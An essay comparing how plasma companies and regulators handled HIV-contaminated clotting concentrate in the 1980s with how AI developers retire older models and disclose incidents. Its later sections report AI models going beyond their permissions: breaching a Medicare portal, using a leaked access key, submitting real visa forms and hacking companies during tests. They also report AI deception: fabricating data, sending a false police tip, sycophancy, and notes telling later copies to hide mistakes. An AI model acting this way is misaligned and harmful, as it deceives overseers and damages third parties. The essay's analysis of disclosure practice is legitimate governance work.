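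On 13 March 1985, Wood (1985) wrote to Geoffrey Savidge at St Thomas' Hospital that Cutter thought it "prudent" to stop selling unheated concentrate for use in Britain. The next day, Minaga (1985) urged a colleague to secure enough of it for Cutter's Japanese company to "survive" until the end of the year. Japan had not yet approved the heated version, and Minaga feared the FDA would soon stop production of the unheated one.

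Harry Meyer of the FDA called the manufacturers together in May and asked them to give up their licences for unheated products. According to *Non-Heat Treat License* (Ojala, 1985), every company had a reason to object. They cited the value of their inventories and the products for which they had no approved heated version, and Hyland said it had 18 million units that would need reworking. Meyer sympathised but replied that nobody in the world should remain exposed to the virus for such reasons.

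Accounts of when Cutter stopped differ because they refer to different decisions:

- **26 October 1984.** Cutter announced that it would stop making unheated Factor VIII. It continued to sell existing stock, and the decision did not cover Factor IX.
- **13 March 1985.** It ended sales for use in Britain.
- **21 June 1985.** It stopped making and distributing all unheated Factor VIII and Factor IX, according to a letter that Cutter Biological (1985) sent to the FDA in August.
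- **26 June 1985.** It told foreign customers that no more would leave its American distribution centres.

The last two dates are probably those of the decision and of the notice to customers abroad. Patients may have continued to use the old product even after that. Cutter told the FDA that it had asked its customers to return unheated stock, but its notice to foreign customers, *Important Product Information Regarding Non-Heat-Treated Antihemophilic Factor (Human)* (1985), contains no such request, so for them Cutter's action was a withdrawal and not a recall. Cutter also accepted in the notice that some countries might be unable to stop at once because they had not approved the heated version.

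Bayer told the *New York Times* in 2003 that Cutter had behaved "responsibly, ethically, and humanely". It said that some customers had doubted the heated product and that some countries had been slow to approve it. Slow approval fits Japan, but it can't explain why Cutter had no plans to introduce the heated product in the rest of the Far East. As for customers' doubts, by late 1984 some doctors in Hong Kong were asking whether Cutter was sending them contaminated medicine.

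### The Canadian Red Cross's old stock

The Canadian Red Cross, a charity, used provincial money to supply the country's concentrate. It had no shareholders, but it too used up its old stock, as *The Risk in Factor Concentrates* (Krever, 1997) describes in detail.

On 16 November 1984 Canada's regulator, the Bureau of Biologics, told the Red Cross that further reliance on unheated Factor VIII "cannot be justified" and that heated concentrate should replace it "as soon as possible". Hyland and Cutter already had Canadian licences for their heated concentrates. Four days later Derek Naylor, who was responsible for blood products at the Red Cross, wrote that the date for introducing heated concentrate depended on how much unheated concentrate was in stock or in production. The next day the Red Cross asked Cutter for another 2.8 million units of unheated concentrate.

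Cutter's note of that conversation exists in two versions. In the original, the Red Cross would also accept heated concentrate, provided Cutter did not indicate anywhere that it was heated. Someone later struck out this condition by hand and changed the note to exclude heated concentrate altogether. Krever thought the condition could only have been meant to hide that heated concentrate was available.

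Naylor presented his plan at a conference in Ottawa on 10 December. The Red Cross had 18,230,400 unheated units in stock or in production, and Canadians used about 817,300 units a week:

18,230,400 ÷ 817,300 = 22.3 weeks

The old stock would therefore last until about 1 May 1985. Distribution of heated concentrate would begin then and reach the whole country within eight weeks. If each patient used 50,000 units a year, the old stock could treat about 365 people for a year.

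Several doctors objected. Peter Koopmann, representing the Canadian Medical Association, wanted the Red Cross to buy heated concentrate immediately, even if it had to destroy the old stock. Robert Card, the Canadian Hemophilia Society's chief medical adviser, proposed giving the first supplies to newly diagnosed patients and people with mild haemophilia, while those with severe haemophilia used up the old stock. He believed most people with severe haemophilia had already been exposed to the virus.

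Card was right that heated concentrate could not help patients who were already infected. But a study of 11 Canadian treatment centres found that, at ten of them, 50 to 80 per cent of patients had HIV, which means 20 to 50 per cent did not. Uninfected patients with severe haemophilia were in great danger from the old stock because they used so much of it.

The conference did not decide what to do with the inventory. The next day Roger Perrault, who ran the Red Cross's transfusion service, told the committee representing the provinces that he would have to deal with it unless they told him to write it off. The minutes record no reply, and he kept the inventory. The officials who could have accepted the loss never had to say openly that patients should use up the stock.

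The Red Cross placed its first order for heated concentrate on 19 December and awarded contracts for 40 million units on 31 January. By then American demand had grown, and in March Cutter warned that its deliveries would be late. Krever concluded that Cutter could have supplied significant quantities if the Red Cross had asked before mid-December.

Limited distribution of heated concentrate began on 1 May 1985, for patients who had rarely or never used concentrate, those known to be free of HIV, young children, and people who normally used cryoprecipitate. This was a sensible order of priority during a shortage. But the Red Cross built up a substantial stock of it in May and June while most patients still received the unheated kind, and it kept to its planned date of 1 July for general distribution. Its officials later said it was a coincidence that the old stock had run out at about the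 time the new supply arrived. Krever rejected this because Naylor's memos and the testimony of doctors at the conference contradicted it.

### Why they used up the old product

*Blood money* (2014), an article in a research ethics journal, argues that Cutter had invested too much in its inventory to destroy it. The inventory probably did matter, but the money spent on making it was a sunk cost, which Cutter could not recover whatever it decided about patients' safety. Cutter could still bring in about $40 a vial, on the *New York Times*' figures, by selling the stock and leaving the risk with the patients. The Red Cross had no such profit to make, but it would have had to pay for a replacement if it had thrown away its stock.

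In November 1984, Cutter's committee discussed heating some finished lots, an alternative to either using the stock as it was or destroying it. The heated lots would have been weaker, but heating them would have cost less than writing off the whole inventory.

Contracts explain some of the exports. The *New York Times* found that Cutter had agreed to supply some customers at fixed prices and expected the old product to be cheaper to make. But in the United States, Peterson told sales staff to switch contract customers to the new product immediately and to negotiate new prices where necessary. Cutter could have made the same offer abroad.

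Shortage is a better reason, but it applied more in 1985 than in late 1984. The Red Cross had come within days of running out of Factor VIII at times in 1983 and 1984, so it had good reason to want a three-month reserve. It could have started building that reserve from heated concentrate in November, when two of its suppliers had some to sell. Instead it ordered none until mid-December, and joined the queue after other buyers had noticed the same evidence.

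Doctors' doubts about heated concentrate were reasonable until the autumn of 1984, and some caution was justified afterwards, since Armour's heating process later proved too weak. These doubts were a reason to offer doctors both products and explain the evidence, but they did not justify sending unheated concentrate to countries where Cutter was not offering the heated version.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

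The inquiries' findings about old stock suggest, by inference, a question for AI developers: should they keep offering an old model after releasing a safer one? OpenAI has both withdrawn and continued to offer GPT-4o, which became sycophantic after an update in April 2025.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with one system that chose a suitable model for each request. It also reported that, in tests designed to provoke flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent with GPT-4o to less than 6 per cent with GPT-5.

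Users protested at once. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others wrote that they had lost a friend. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers could have it back. By 12 August all of them could select it, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, though businesses could still use the model in their own software for the time being. OpenAI explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had given newer models more of the warmth people missed. Since only paying users could choose GPT-4o, the figure probably understates how popular it was among people who had the choice. ChatGPT had several hundred million users, so 0.1 per cent was still several hundred thousand people.

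OpenAI did not present either removal as a safety measure, although it had evidence that might have justified a removal on safety grounds. In October 2025, alongside its estimates of distress among users, it reported that clinicians had compared GPT-4o with an updated GPT-5 in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance. The newer model gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers. Under the Institute of Medicine's rule, a result like this should prompt a review of whether to keep the old model. OpenAI published no such review, and subscribers could choose GPT-4o for another three and a half months.

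It did take a narrower precaution in September 2025, when it began to send some sensitive conversations to a more careful model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Like the Canadian priority list, this gave the safer version first to those who seemed to need it most. However, it depended on software detecting distress, and some subscribers resented being switched to a model they hadn't chosen.

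People with haemophilia were also attached to their product, but they needed it medically, while most people who preferred GPT-4o could do the same tasks with another model. Heated concentrate gave patients nearly everything they valued in the old kind, because heat destroyed the virus and left most of the Factor VIII intact. It may be harder to separate what people liked about GPT-4o from what was wrong with it, because warmth and flattery can be difficult to tell apart.

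The removal itself may have harmed some users. A lonely person who talks to a model every night could take its sudden disappearance badly, which is a good reason to give notice, help users with the change and perhaps withdraw the model gradually. It is a weaker reason to keep the model indefinitely, because the people most attached to it may also be those most at risk from its flattery.

### When the old version is an open-weight model

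People can keep the old version of an open-weight model after its developer releases a safer one, as the history of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, shows.

Runway published version 1.5 of the image generator Stable Diffusion in October 2022. A month later Stability AI released version 2.0, after filtering sexual images out of the training data. Many users disliked the results and stayed with 1.5, which they could run and adapt on their own computers. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a dataset used to train version 1.5 contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. It recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing models based on 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Runway deleted its official download in August 2024 without giving a public reason, and another account soon offered a copy on the same website.

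Several measures can still reduce the harm from such a model:

- The developer can ask hosting sites to remove copies and modified versions. Determined people will find the files elsewhere, but casual users may not bother.
- Companies that run the model for customers on their own servers can switch it off. This could reach many people, because large models need expensive hardware that most users don't own.
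- The developer can publish a warning and a corrected version. Businesses that want to avoid the harm will probably change, but people who value the dangerous ability have no reason to.
- Others can protect the likely victims. If a model is good at finding flaws in a certain program, for instance, the program's makers can repair them.

A safer version does little against deliberate misuse. It works best against accidental harm, such as bad medical advice, where users want the fault removed as much as the developer does.

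## Disclosing what the firm has learned

Doctors and patients could refuse an unsafe vial only if somebody told them about the danger, and the manufacturers knew of it early. On 9 July 1982, a week before the CDC published its report on the first three haemophilia patients with AIDS, the FDA described the cases in a letter to makers of plasma products and said there was concern about transmission through blood. The Infected Blood Inquiry thought it almost inescapable that the companies knew of a real risk from that month. Cutter added an AIDS warning to its American product information 17 months after the letter, and some makers apparently never added one to the leaflets they supplied in Britain.

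### How the companies had warned about hepatitis

The companies had already been writing warnings for years. In 1975 Cutter told doctors to assume that its concentrate, Koate, contained a hepatitis virus. It passed on advice to prefer single-donor products for people with mild haemophilia, and suggested that doctors explain the risk to patients so that they would be less resentful if they fell ill. The Infected Blood Inquiry considered this the clearest warning of the period.

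Other makers softened the message. Immuno mentioned healthy donors and tested donations in its leaflet before conceding that the risk "cannot be entirely excluded". Armour wrote that users could not assume the product was free of hepatitis, which means nearly the same as Cutter's warning but is much easier to overlook. Hyland printed a blunt warning on the bottle but called the risk "unknown" in the leaflet.

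None of the firms mentioned non-A, non-B hepatitis in their warnings. They tied the warnings to the test for hepatitis B, so a reader could reasonably expect the danger to shrink as the test improved. They also wrote for regulators and doctors, although many patients injected the product at home.

### A year's delay over AIDS

Alpha was the first company to warn the public about AIDS, in a press release on 7 January 1983. It also reported that AIDS had risen within a year from the seventh to the second most common cause of death among people with haemophilia. Alpha admitted that the evidence against Factor VIII was not absolute proof, which shows that a company could describe an uncertain risk without hiding or exaggerating it.

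Nine days earlier, on 29 December 1982, Edward Cutter of Cutter Laboratories had urged his colleagues to add an AIDS warning to the company's literature. He wrote that little was known but "litigation is inevitable", and that the company had to show it was passing on what it did know. He wanted a warning in the package insert, training for the sales force and a letter to blood specialists, because most doctors would not read the insert.

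The Infected Blood Inquiry did not establish what happened to this memo. Cutter discussed a warning with the FDA in November 1983 and added it to its American product information in December. In it, Cutter said that a few people with haemophilia had developed AIDS, that nobody knew the mechanism, and that doctors and patients should weigh the benefits of treatment against a possible risk. Cutter had known all of this in January, so it could have written the same warning then.

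The earliest British version of Cutter's warning that the inquiry could find dates from March 1984, and so does the earliest warning from Alpha. Immuno's leaflets from the early and mid-1980s do not mention AIDS, and neither does the British literature for Armour's concentrate, Factorate. Christopher Bishop, who worked in marketing for Armour's British subsidiary, testified that the company's scientists and the licensing authority were responsible for the wording. He said that without firm evidence against a product, the lack of a warning had not concerned him.

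The British and Canadian inquiries differ on when American makers added warnings to their inserts. Krever, who led the Canadian inquiry, gave the dates as October 1983 for Armour, January 1984 for Cutter and March 1984 for Hyland. The British Infected Blood Inquiry had a Cutter leaflet dated December 1983, found no sign in British material of the warnings Krever attributed to Armour and Hyland, and noted that he had cited no evidence for his dates. The one-month difference for Cutter may be only the time between printing the leaflet and packing it. Both inquiries could be right about Armour, since Krever was describing American inserts, and if so, Armour warned its American customers but not its British ones.

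It is uncertain whether earlier warnings would have changed British practice. Specialists had discussed the risk among themselves since September 1982. Arthur Bloom received Alpha's press release with a letter dated 16 March 1983, seven weeks before he told patients that the cause of AIDS was "quite unknown". The British affiliates of Hyland and Armour wrote about AIDS in May 1983, but only after Bloom's statement. Armour began by saying that there was "little evidence" against plasma products.

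The Infected Blood Inquiry still saw a real possibility that doctors and officials would have acted sooner if all the main makers had issued warnings. This is plausible because a company that admits a danger in its own product is harder to dismiss than an outside critic. A printed warning would also have helped doctors outside the haemophilia centres, who had not attended the specialists' meetings.

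### Armour and Alfred Prince

By 1985 the companies relied on heat treatment to make concentrate safe. Armour heated its dried concentrate at 60°C for 30 hours, while Cutter used 68°C for 72 hours. Armour hired Alfred Prince, a virologist at the New York Blood Center who had warned about non-A non-B hepatitis in 1974, to find out how well its method worked against HIV. *The Risk in Factor Concentrates* uses Armour's papers to reconstruct what followed. Armour made written submissions to Krever but declined to provide witnesses, so its account comes mostly from documents.

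Prince added a known quantity of HIV to samples of concentrate, freeze-dried and heated them, and measured how much infectious virus was left. Virologists express such results in logs, or powers of ten. If a process achieves a reduction of *k* logs, then

virus remaining = virus at the start × 10⁻ᵏ

A three-log process reduces 100,000 virus particles per millilitre to 100, and a five-log process reduces them to one. Manufacturers generally aimed for five logs, but Canada's Bureau of Biologics regarded six as the accepted standard.

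On 5 April 1985 Prince reported a virus reduction of about three logs for the Factor VIII that Armour was about to sell in Canada. One of those logs came from freeze-drying, which had not made the old unheated concentrate safe. A week later the bureau licensed the product. Its reviewer, Wark Boucher, had written that Armour's process achieved at least six logs, but he could not later recall which documents he had relied on, and the government could not find any. In August Prince told Armour that samples of two other products still contained infectious virus after 30 hours of heating.

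Other evidence favoured Armour. J. S. McDougal, a researcher at the CDC, had found no virus in heated concentrate, but his test could not detect fewer than 100 particles per millilitre. If he had started with 100,000 per millilitre or fewer, a process that cut the virus only a thousandfold would have left no more than about 100, and could have looked completely effective. According to an Armour memo of October 1985, McDougal agreed that Prince's type of test was better at finding small amounts of virus.

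An Armour committee discussed Prince's results on 15 October 1985. It decided it would be "unwise" to give the FDA what it called preliminary results before doing more tests. The members believed competitors were using a less sensitive test, and feared losing contracts in Canada and France if only Armour's product appeared to contain live virus. One senior officer said the issue was "not one of regulation, but rather marketing". Another wanted to immediately switch to heating the product longer at a higher temperature, but colleagues objected that the change would be slow and very expensive.

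Prince then asked to publish his results without naming the company. Armour refused in November. William Terry, who ran its research laboratory, wrote that the data "taken in isolation could only be confusing" to scientists, doctors and the public. By then Armour had received reports that four patients in Britain and the Netherlands had tested positive for HIV after using its heated concentrate. A fifth report came from North Carolina in December.

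### What Armour told regulators

Armour's laboratory repeated the work between October and December 1985 and also found that infectious virus survived. In February 1986 Terry recommended withdrawing all heated concentrate made from plasma that had not been tested for HIV antibodies. Armour decided to consult the FDA first.

At a meeting on 25 February, the company told David Aronson of the FDA about the Dutch and British cases. It showed him a favourable German study and its own laboratory's results, which indicated a reduction of at least five logs in the Factor VIII sold in Canada. Aronson judged the process adequate. Prince's studies do not appear in Armour's record of that meeting or in its record of a meeting with British officials a week later. In May, Terry examined the German study and concluded that its methods were faulty.

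Armour had withheld Prince's results partly because it had no data to compare them with, but it showed the FDA the German study before its own senior scientist had checked it. A company that demands more confirmation for bad news than for good will mislead a regulator even if every document it supplies is genuine.

Canadian regulations required manufacturers to immediately report any alleged deficiency in a drug. Armour never told the Bureau of Biologics about Prince's studies, which the bureau first saw in 1995, through Krever's inquiry.

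Other people made the doubts public. Peter Jones, who directed the haemophilia centre in Newcastle, said at a conference in February 1986 that heating might not fully inactivate HIV, and asked British regulators to have Armour's product withheld. According to a summary of evidence on the Infected Blood Inquiry's website, he later apologised to the DHSS for making his view public. Prince repeated his experiments independently of Armour and published them in *The Lancet* in May. In June the journal added that two patients infected after using heated concentrate had received a kind heated at 60°C for 30 hours. Armour was the only American maker using that process.

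### Britain withdrew the product and Canada kept it

On 29 September 1986 Frank Hill of Birmingham Children's Hospital told Armour that two more patients had tested positive. The company informed the DHSS the same day. Within a week, after consulting the department, it withdrew all its Factorate products from Britain and gave up its licences there.

The Canadian Red Cross also wanted to withdraw Armour's concentrate, and by 14 October it had replacement stock at all its centres. But the Bureau of Biologics waited for the FDA, which decided to recall only concentrate made from untested plasma. On 17 October the bureau's director, John Furesz, wrote that Armour's product was "non-hazardous" with respect to HIV if it came from tested plasma. The Red Cross resumed distribution three days later.

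Antibody tests miss donors infected with HIV too recently to have made antibodies, so heating still had to protect patients from those donations. In the first four months of 1987, patients in western Canada began to use three lots that Armour had made from tested plasma. Six in the Vancouver area, five of them children, contracted HIV, as did one in Edmonton and one in Winnipeg. Robert Remis, an epidemiologist who investigated for the government, found no manufacturing error and concluded that HIV could survive Armour's process even when staff followed it properly. Armour and the Canadian authorities withdrew the product in November and December 1987.

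In October 1986, Armour applied to the FDA for approval of a 68°C process, a year after its officer proposed hotter treatment. The FDA approved it in 11 weeks. Armour sent the last four lots made by the old process to Canada to fulfil a contract.

Armour's secrecy cannot fully explain the infections of 1987, because Prince's findings had been in print for eight months and the Canadian regulator knew why Armour had left the British market. But Boucher testified that the studies would have affected his decision in 1985. Furesz defended his letter of October 1986 partly by saying that the bureau had no evidence that Armour's process was inefficient, though Armour had held such evidence for 18 months when he wrote it.

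### The criminal trial

Krever concluded that Armour should have told the Bureau of Biologics about Prince's findings. Canadian prosecutors later charged Armour, its former vice-president Michael Rodell, Roger Perrault of the Red Cross, Furesz and Boucher with criminal negligence. In October 2007 Justice Mary Lou Benotto acquitted all five. According to the Infected Blood Inquiry's summary, she found it would have been "unreasonable and irresponsible" for Armour to thrust Prince's studies into the community at a time of great uncertainty.

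Her finding conflicts with Krever's less than it seems to, because a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and Krever was not deciding criminal guilt. She also had a good reason to worry about publicity, since frightened patients might have stopped treating their bleeds or returned to unheated concentrate, which was much more dangerous. But the risk of alarming the public with disputed data is a poor argument against giving the data in confidence to the regulator, whose scientists could have compared Prince's method with McDougal's and asked for more tests.

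### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

AI developers face a similar decision about disclosure when a test reveals something troubling, though this is an inference. In 2026 they began to publish many more accounts of their models' misbehaviour. Most of these accounts concern models in training or testing, not products in public use.

Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that OpenAI published six such cases in mid-September. The earliest dated from the previous October. In one, a model used an access key that someone had left exposed online, and then invented earnings figures. In another, a model put files on the public internet to satisfy a request for citations. By 16 October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases in all, most from May or June.

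With the September cases, OpenAI announced targets for future disclosure. It aimed to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within 12 if they needed a closer look. Complicated cases, particularly those involving other organisations, would take longer, although OpenAI might issue a preliminary notice before finishing its investigation. It also reserved the right to delay details for legal or security reasons.

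These targets make some delays visible, but their usefulness depends on when the clock starts. If it starts only when staff decide that a case is ready, staff can still take months to decide without missing the target. The slower track also covers the cases outsiders may most need to know about.

One such case began in June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this in August but told the authorities only in September, through a general email address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach at the United Nations on 23 September. OpenAI then apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026),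 the company said the breach happened during training of an internal model without the safeguards of its public products. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were also delays in Canberra.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a comparable case at Anthropic. The company asked a model under test to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

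| Incident | Happened | Developer discovered it | Organisation affected learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June 2026 | August | September | 23 September |
| Anthropic: visa forms | One in May, 19 in August 2026 | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic: false police tip | July 2026 | Late September | Early October | 9 October |

Going by the dates in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), Anthropic took more than four months to discover the first visa application but told the State Department within about two weeks of finding out. Its main failure was in monitoring. OpenAI took about two months to notice the Medicare breach, then chose to wait another month before telling anyone in Australia. A disclosure deadline can shorten only the delay after discovery.

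*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. It also found that no such breakout had clearly met US states' legal definitions of a reportable incident, so companies mostly chose for themselves when to disclose.

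### Test findings and released products

An incident in testing, before any customer has used the model, is less urgent than one in a released product only if the harm stays inside the developer's computers. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, was not OpenAI's customer and had not agreed to any test. It depended on OpenAI to explain what the agent had done.

Test results also matter to customers if the product on sale has the same fault. Prince's findings came from a laboratory, but they concerned a medicine that people were injecting. OpenAI reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes in about 2 per cent of its internal summaries instructing later copies to hide mistakes and invent missing data. If a released model still does this, its users need to know. OpenAI cautioned that its published cases are examples and do not measure how often such behaviour occurs,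 so users can't infer a product's reliability from them.

Some failures happen between testing and public release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure, on platforms that Anthropic's contractors used. Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report that corrected an earlier one. The correction was embarrassing, but anyone relying on the earlier report needed it.

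### Reasons for delay

Companies often wait because they do not yet have all the facts. On 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts quickly to report soon, and said it would update the account if details changed. The search missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August and reported it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), after searching about 481 million transcripts.

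The first report was therefore incomplete, but waiting for the wider search would have kept the three known cases from the public for almost six more weeks. OpenAI waited until it had completed its investigation of the Medicare breach, and later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Early reports do the least harm when they state what is still unknown, as Alpha's did in 1983.

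Companies have less reason to delay telling people that they are safe, but they need to check such statements too. In October 1986 the Canadian Red Cross assured doctors that all the Factor VIII it was distributing came from plasma tested for HIV. The doctors took this to cover all concentrate, but one Red Cross centre was still distributing untested Factor IX in May 1987.

Legal exposure is a harder problem. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed, and when engineers knew, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps someone trying to prevent the next incident. Disclosure also invites further questions. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic to ask for a second time whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in its tests before 23 July.

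Edward Cutter thought the prospect of lawsuits was a reason to disclose. His argument works best for a warning given before people are harmed, because the warning lets them protect themselves and shows that the company took care. A report written after the harm may help the people suing, but withholding it does not remove that risk. Armour's unpublished studies eventually became exhibits in a public inquiry, along with the minutes explaining why the company had withheld them.

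Security can justify withholding details from the public. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but Anthropic said it had notified each government agency affected. Telling the agencies but not the public was sensible, because an attacker could exploit a published flaw before the owner repaired it, and the owner cannot repair a flaw it does not know about. Security was therefore a reason for OpenAI to contact Services Australia in August, even if it kept the details from everyone else.

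A developer that searches thoroughly for incidents may also seem more dangerous than one that searches less. Armour had the same worry when it thought its competitors were using a less sensitive HIV test. AI companies can reduce the problem by publishing how much they searched as well as what they found. Anthropic did this in September, when it reported that its models had reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the wider search and found no further cases as serious as the four break-ins. It discovered the visa applications later that month.

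## What regulators can require, and why they act late

Regulators cannot act on evidence that a company keeps to itself, and Canada's Bureau of Biologics first saw Alfred Prince's studies ten years after Armour received them. But officials in Washington and London were slow for other reasons. By mid-1983 they had most of the evidence anyone had about AIDS and concentrate, and legal powers to stop its sale.

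### How the FDA used its powers

The FDA could suspend a company's licence, seize its products, and go to court for an injunction or a prosecution, but it had no formal power to order a recall. Every recall was legally voluntary, even one the agency had requested, although the FDA could probably have given itself the power to order recalls by issuing a regulation. It seldom needed that power. The Institute of Medicine explains that companies usually did what the FDA suggested, because suspending a licence closed the business at once and an attempt to seize a product would almost certainly have ruined its market.

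This informality let the agency avoid slow and costly formal proceedings. It also meant that officials had to stay on good terms with the companies, which supplied much of their information. When Michael Rodell warned in July 1983 that automatic recalls could exhaust the supply of concentrate, the FDA apparently had nobody who could check his figures.

The FDA's Blood Products Advisory Committee could not fill the gap. Blood banks and manufacturers were prominent on the committee, and it had no consumer members to balance them. The Institute of Medicine suggested that such committees might need fewer specialists and more people skilled in weighing evidence. That could have reduced conflicts of interest, but members who knew little about plasma might have been even easier to alarm with talk of shortages. The Institute also proposed placing analysts inside the agency, which seems more useful.

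The FDA also preferred to act by consensus. When scientists agreed, companies followed its advice without enforcement, but concentrate stayed on sale while the agency waited for disagreements to be settled. The CDC could warn of a danger on less evidence because it did not have to regulate anyone, and the Institute thought it sensible for other agencies to be more cautious. But this division left the officials most worried about concentrate with no power over it.

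The Reagan administration wanted less regulation, which probably added to the delay. In February 1981 it had ordered a White House review of new rules, but a recall did not need that review, so the order itself cannot explain the delay. The heads of the FDA, the CDC and the National Institutes of Health also all changed between 1982 and 1984, as did the Assistant Secretary for Health. Officials several levels below them seem to have made most of the decisions about blood.

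### Five explanations for the delay

The Institute of Medicine examined four occasions on which the FDA held back. In March 1983 it did not ask for a recall of products from unscreened donors. In July 1983 it rejected automatic recalls. It left unheated concentrate on the market after the heated kind became available. And it took until 1991 to recommend tracing people who had received blood from infected donors. The Institute considered five possible explanations:

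- The FDA did not have enough evidence to act legally.
- It had the evidence, but acting might have harmed patients more than it helped them.
- It lacked the staff or money.
- Its routines and its relationships with the industry held it back.
- It feared the economic or political consequences.

Of the possible explanations for the delay, only a lack of legal grounds was easy to reject, and not in every case. In July 1983, nobody seems to have doubted that the FDA could require automatic recalls. But it had weaker grounds for banning only unheated concentrate until October 1984, when evidence showed that heat inactivates the virus.

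A shortage of staff or money probably does not explain the FDA's decision in March 1983, because companies bear nearly all the cost of a recall. The Institute could not rule it out for July, when the FDA may have had too few staff to develop its own policy. Nor could it rule out concern for patients, institutional habits or political fear on either occasion, but it warned that this did not show they had affected the decisions. Officials rarely record in minutes that they fear a company or a minister, so a search of the files was unlikely to settle whether these explanations were right.

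The delay over tracing is the most revealing of the four. Tracing recipients did not threaten the supply of concentrate, there was ample evidence for it by 1985, and the Institute found no sign that anyone had lobbied against it, yet the FDA still took six years. Fear of a shortage therefore cannot fully explain the FDA's slowness, and habit is a more plausible explanation.

The FDA also passed over several small precautions. It could have required a company to withdraw one unheated vial for every heated vial it distributed. It could have told blood banks to use blood from screened donors first, or to search their freezers for cryoprecipitate from donors who had since developed AIDS. The Institute thought officials might have overlooked such steps because each would have prevented only a few infections. But the steps would also have caused little or no harm, so officials did not need to settle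 the argument about AIDS before taking them.

### A warning that ministers never saw

In Britain the best early advice came from Spence Galbraith, the head of disease surveillance. On 9 May 1983 he wrote to Ian Field, a senior doctor at the DHSS, urging the department to withdraw American blood products until the risk of AIDS was clearer. According to the Infected Blood Inquiry, he argued that the cause was probably an infectious agent in blood and that nobody could ensure a product was free of it. He added that the small number of cases did not mean a small risk, because the disease took so long to appear. More than 60 per cent of AIDS patients had died within a year of diagnosis.

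Diana Walford, the department's medical officer for blood, called Galbraith's suggestion "premature" and thought it unbalanced because he had not considered the danger of losing a major source of Factor VIII. Officials also dropped the idea of a working party on AIDS. Nobody passed the letter to ministers, the Chief Medical Officer, the haemophilia centre directors or the committee that advised on drug safety. John Patten, who became a junior health minister that June, told the inquiry that he would probably have "pressed the panic button" if he had seen the letter.

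Walford was right that withdrawal carried risks, and she had some expert support. The virologist John Craske, who had discussed the matter with Galbraith, was not sure that the evidence yet justified withdrawal. But he thought the department would have to face the question soon, and that starting early would make a rational decision easier. Walford's role may also look larger than it was, because she was the only DHSS civil servant from the early 1980s to give evidence in person.

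The more serious fault was to treat the choice as one between American concentrate and no treatment. Doctors could have postponed non-urgent operations, given more cryoprecipitate, suspended preventive treatment at home, or kept imported concentrate for emergencies. The inquiry found no evidence that the department had assessed any combination of these measures. Officials met on 3 June to discuss "recent media reports on AIDS", but considered neither Galbraith's letter nor changes in treatment.

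Later that month the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental body, recommended that its members avoid clotting products made from large plasma pools "wherever possible", a phrase Britain had asked for. The council also recommended telling doctors and patients about the risks and how to reduce them. The British government accepted the recommendation but did not act on either point. An official assured ministers that Britain normally negotiated such texts so that it would not have to change its policies.

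The department thought doctors were responsible for informing their patients. Yet in September 1982 the Secretary of State, Norman Fowler, had run a public campaign about whooping cough, and the department believed the campaign had saved lives. Officials could therefore have informed people with haemophilia if they had thought it their duty.

### The decision of 13 July 1983

Joseph Smith chaired the sub-committee on biological products of the Committee on Safety of Medicines. On 28 March 1983 he asked the DHSS for a meeting about AIDS and blood products, which took place 15 weeks later. American AIDS cases were doubling about every six months, so they would have grown by half in that time.

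Smith prepared an agenda that, unusually, included possible conclusions. He had written "Impracticable on grounds of supply" beside the question of withdrawing concentrate. The members also had a paper by Leslie Fowler of the DHSS, who doubted that a single virus caused AIDS and wondered whether concentrate itself was to blame. The Infected Blood Inquiry observed that this possibility was also a reason to stop importing concentrate.

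The sub-committee decided not to recommend withdrawal, even of American products alone. It considered the risk small and the supply of alternatives inadequate. Three mistaken beliefs seem to have influenced it:

- **Cryoprecipitate was too scarce.** Richard Lane, who ran the Elstree laboratory, had ruled out making a freeze-dried version there. But regional transfusion centres could make the ordinary kind, and several of their directors told the inquiry that they could have increased production in days or weeks. They were speaking nearly 40 years later. One, Jean Harrison, thought there would have been too little to treat everyone preventively, so some patients might have had to wait until they bled.
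- **Britain would soon make enough of its own concentrate.** Smith thought this was only months away. Elstree never managed it for England and Wales.
- **Haemophilia doctors had already adopted a policy to minimise the risk.** Walford later described their advice as at most a "slight improvement on business as usual".

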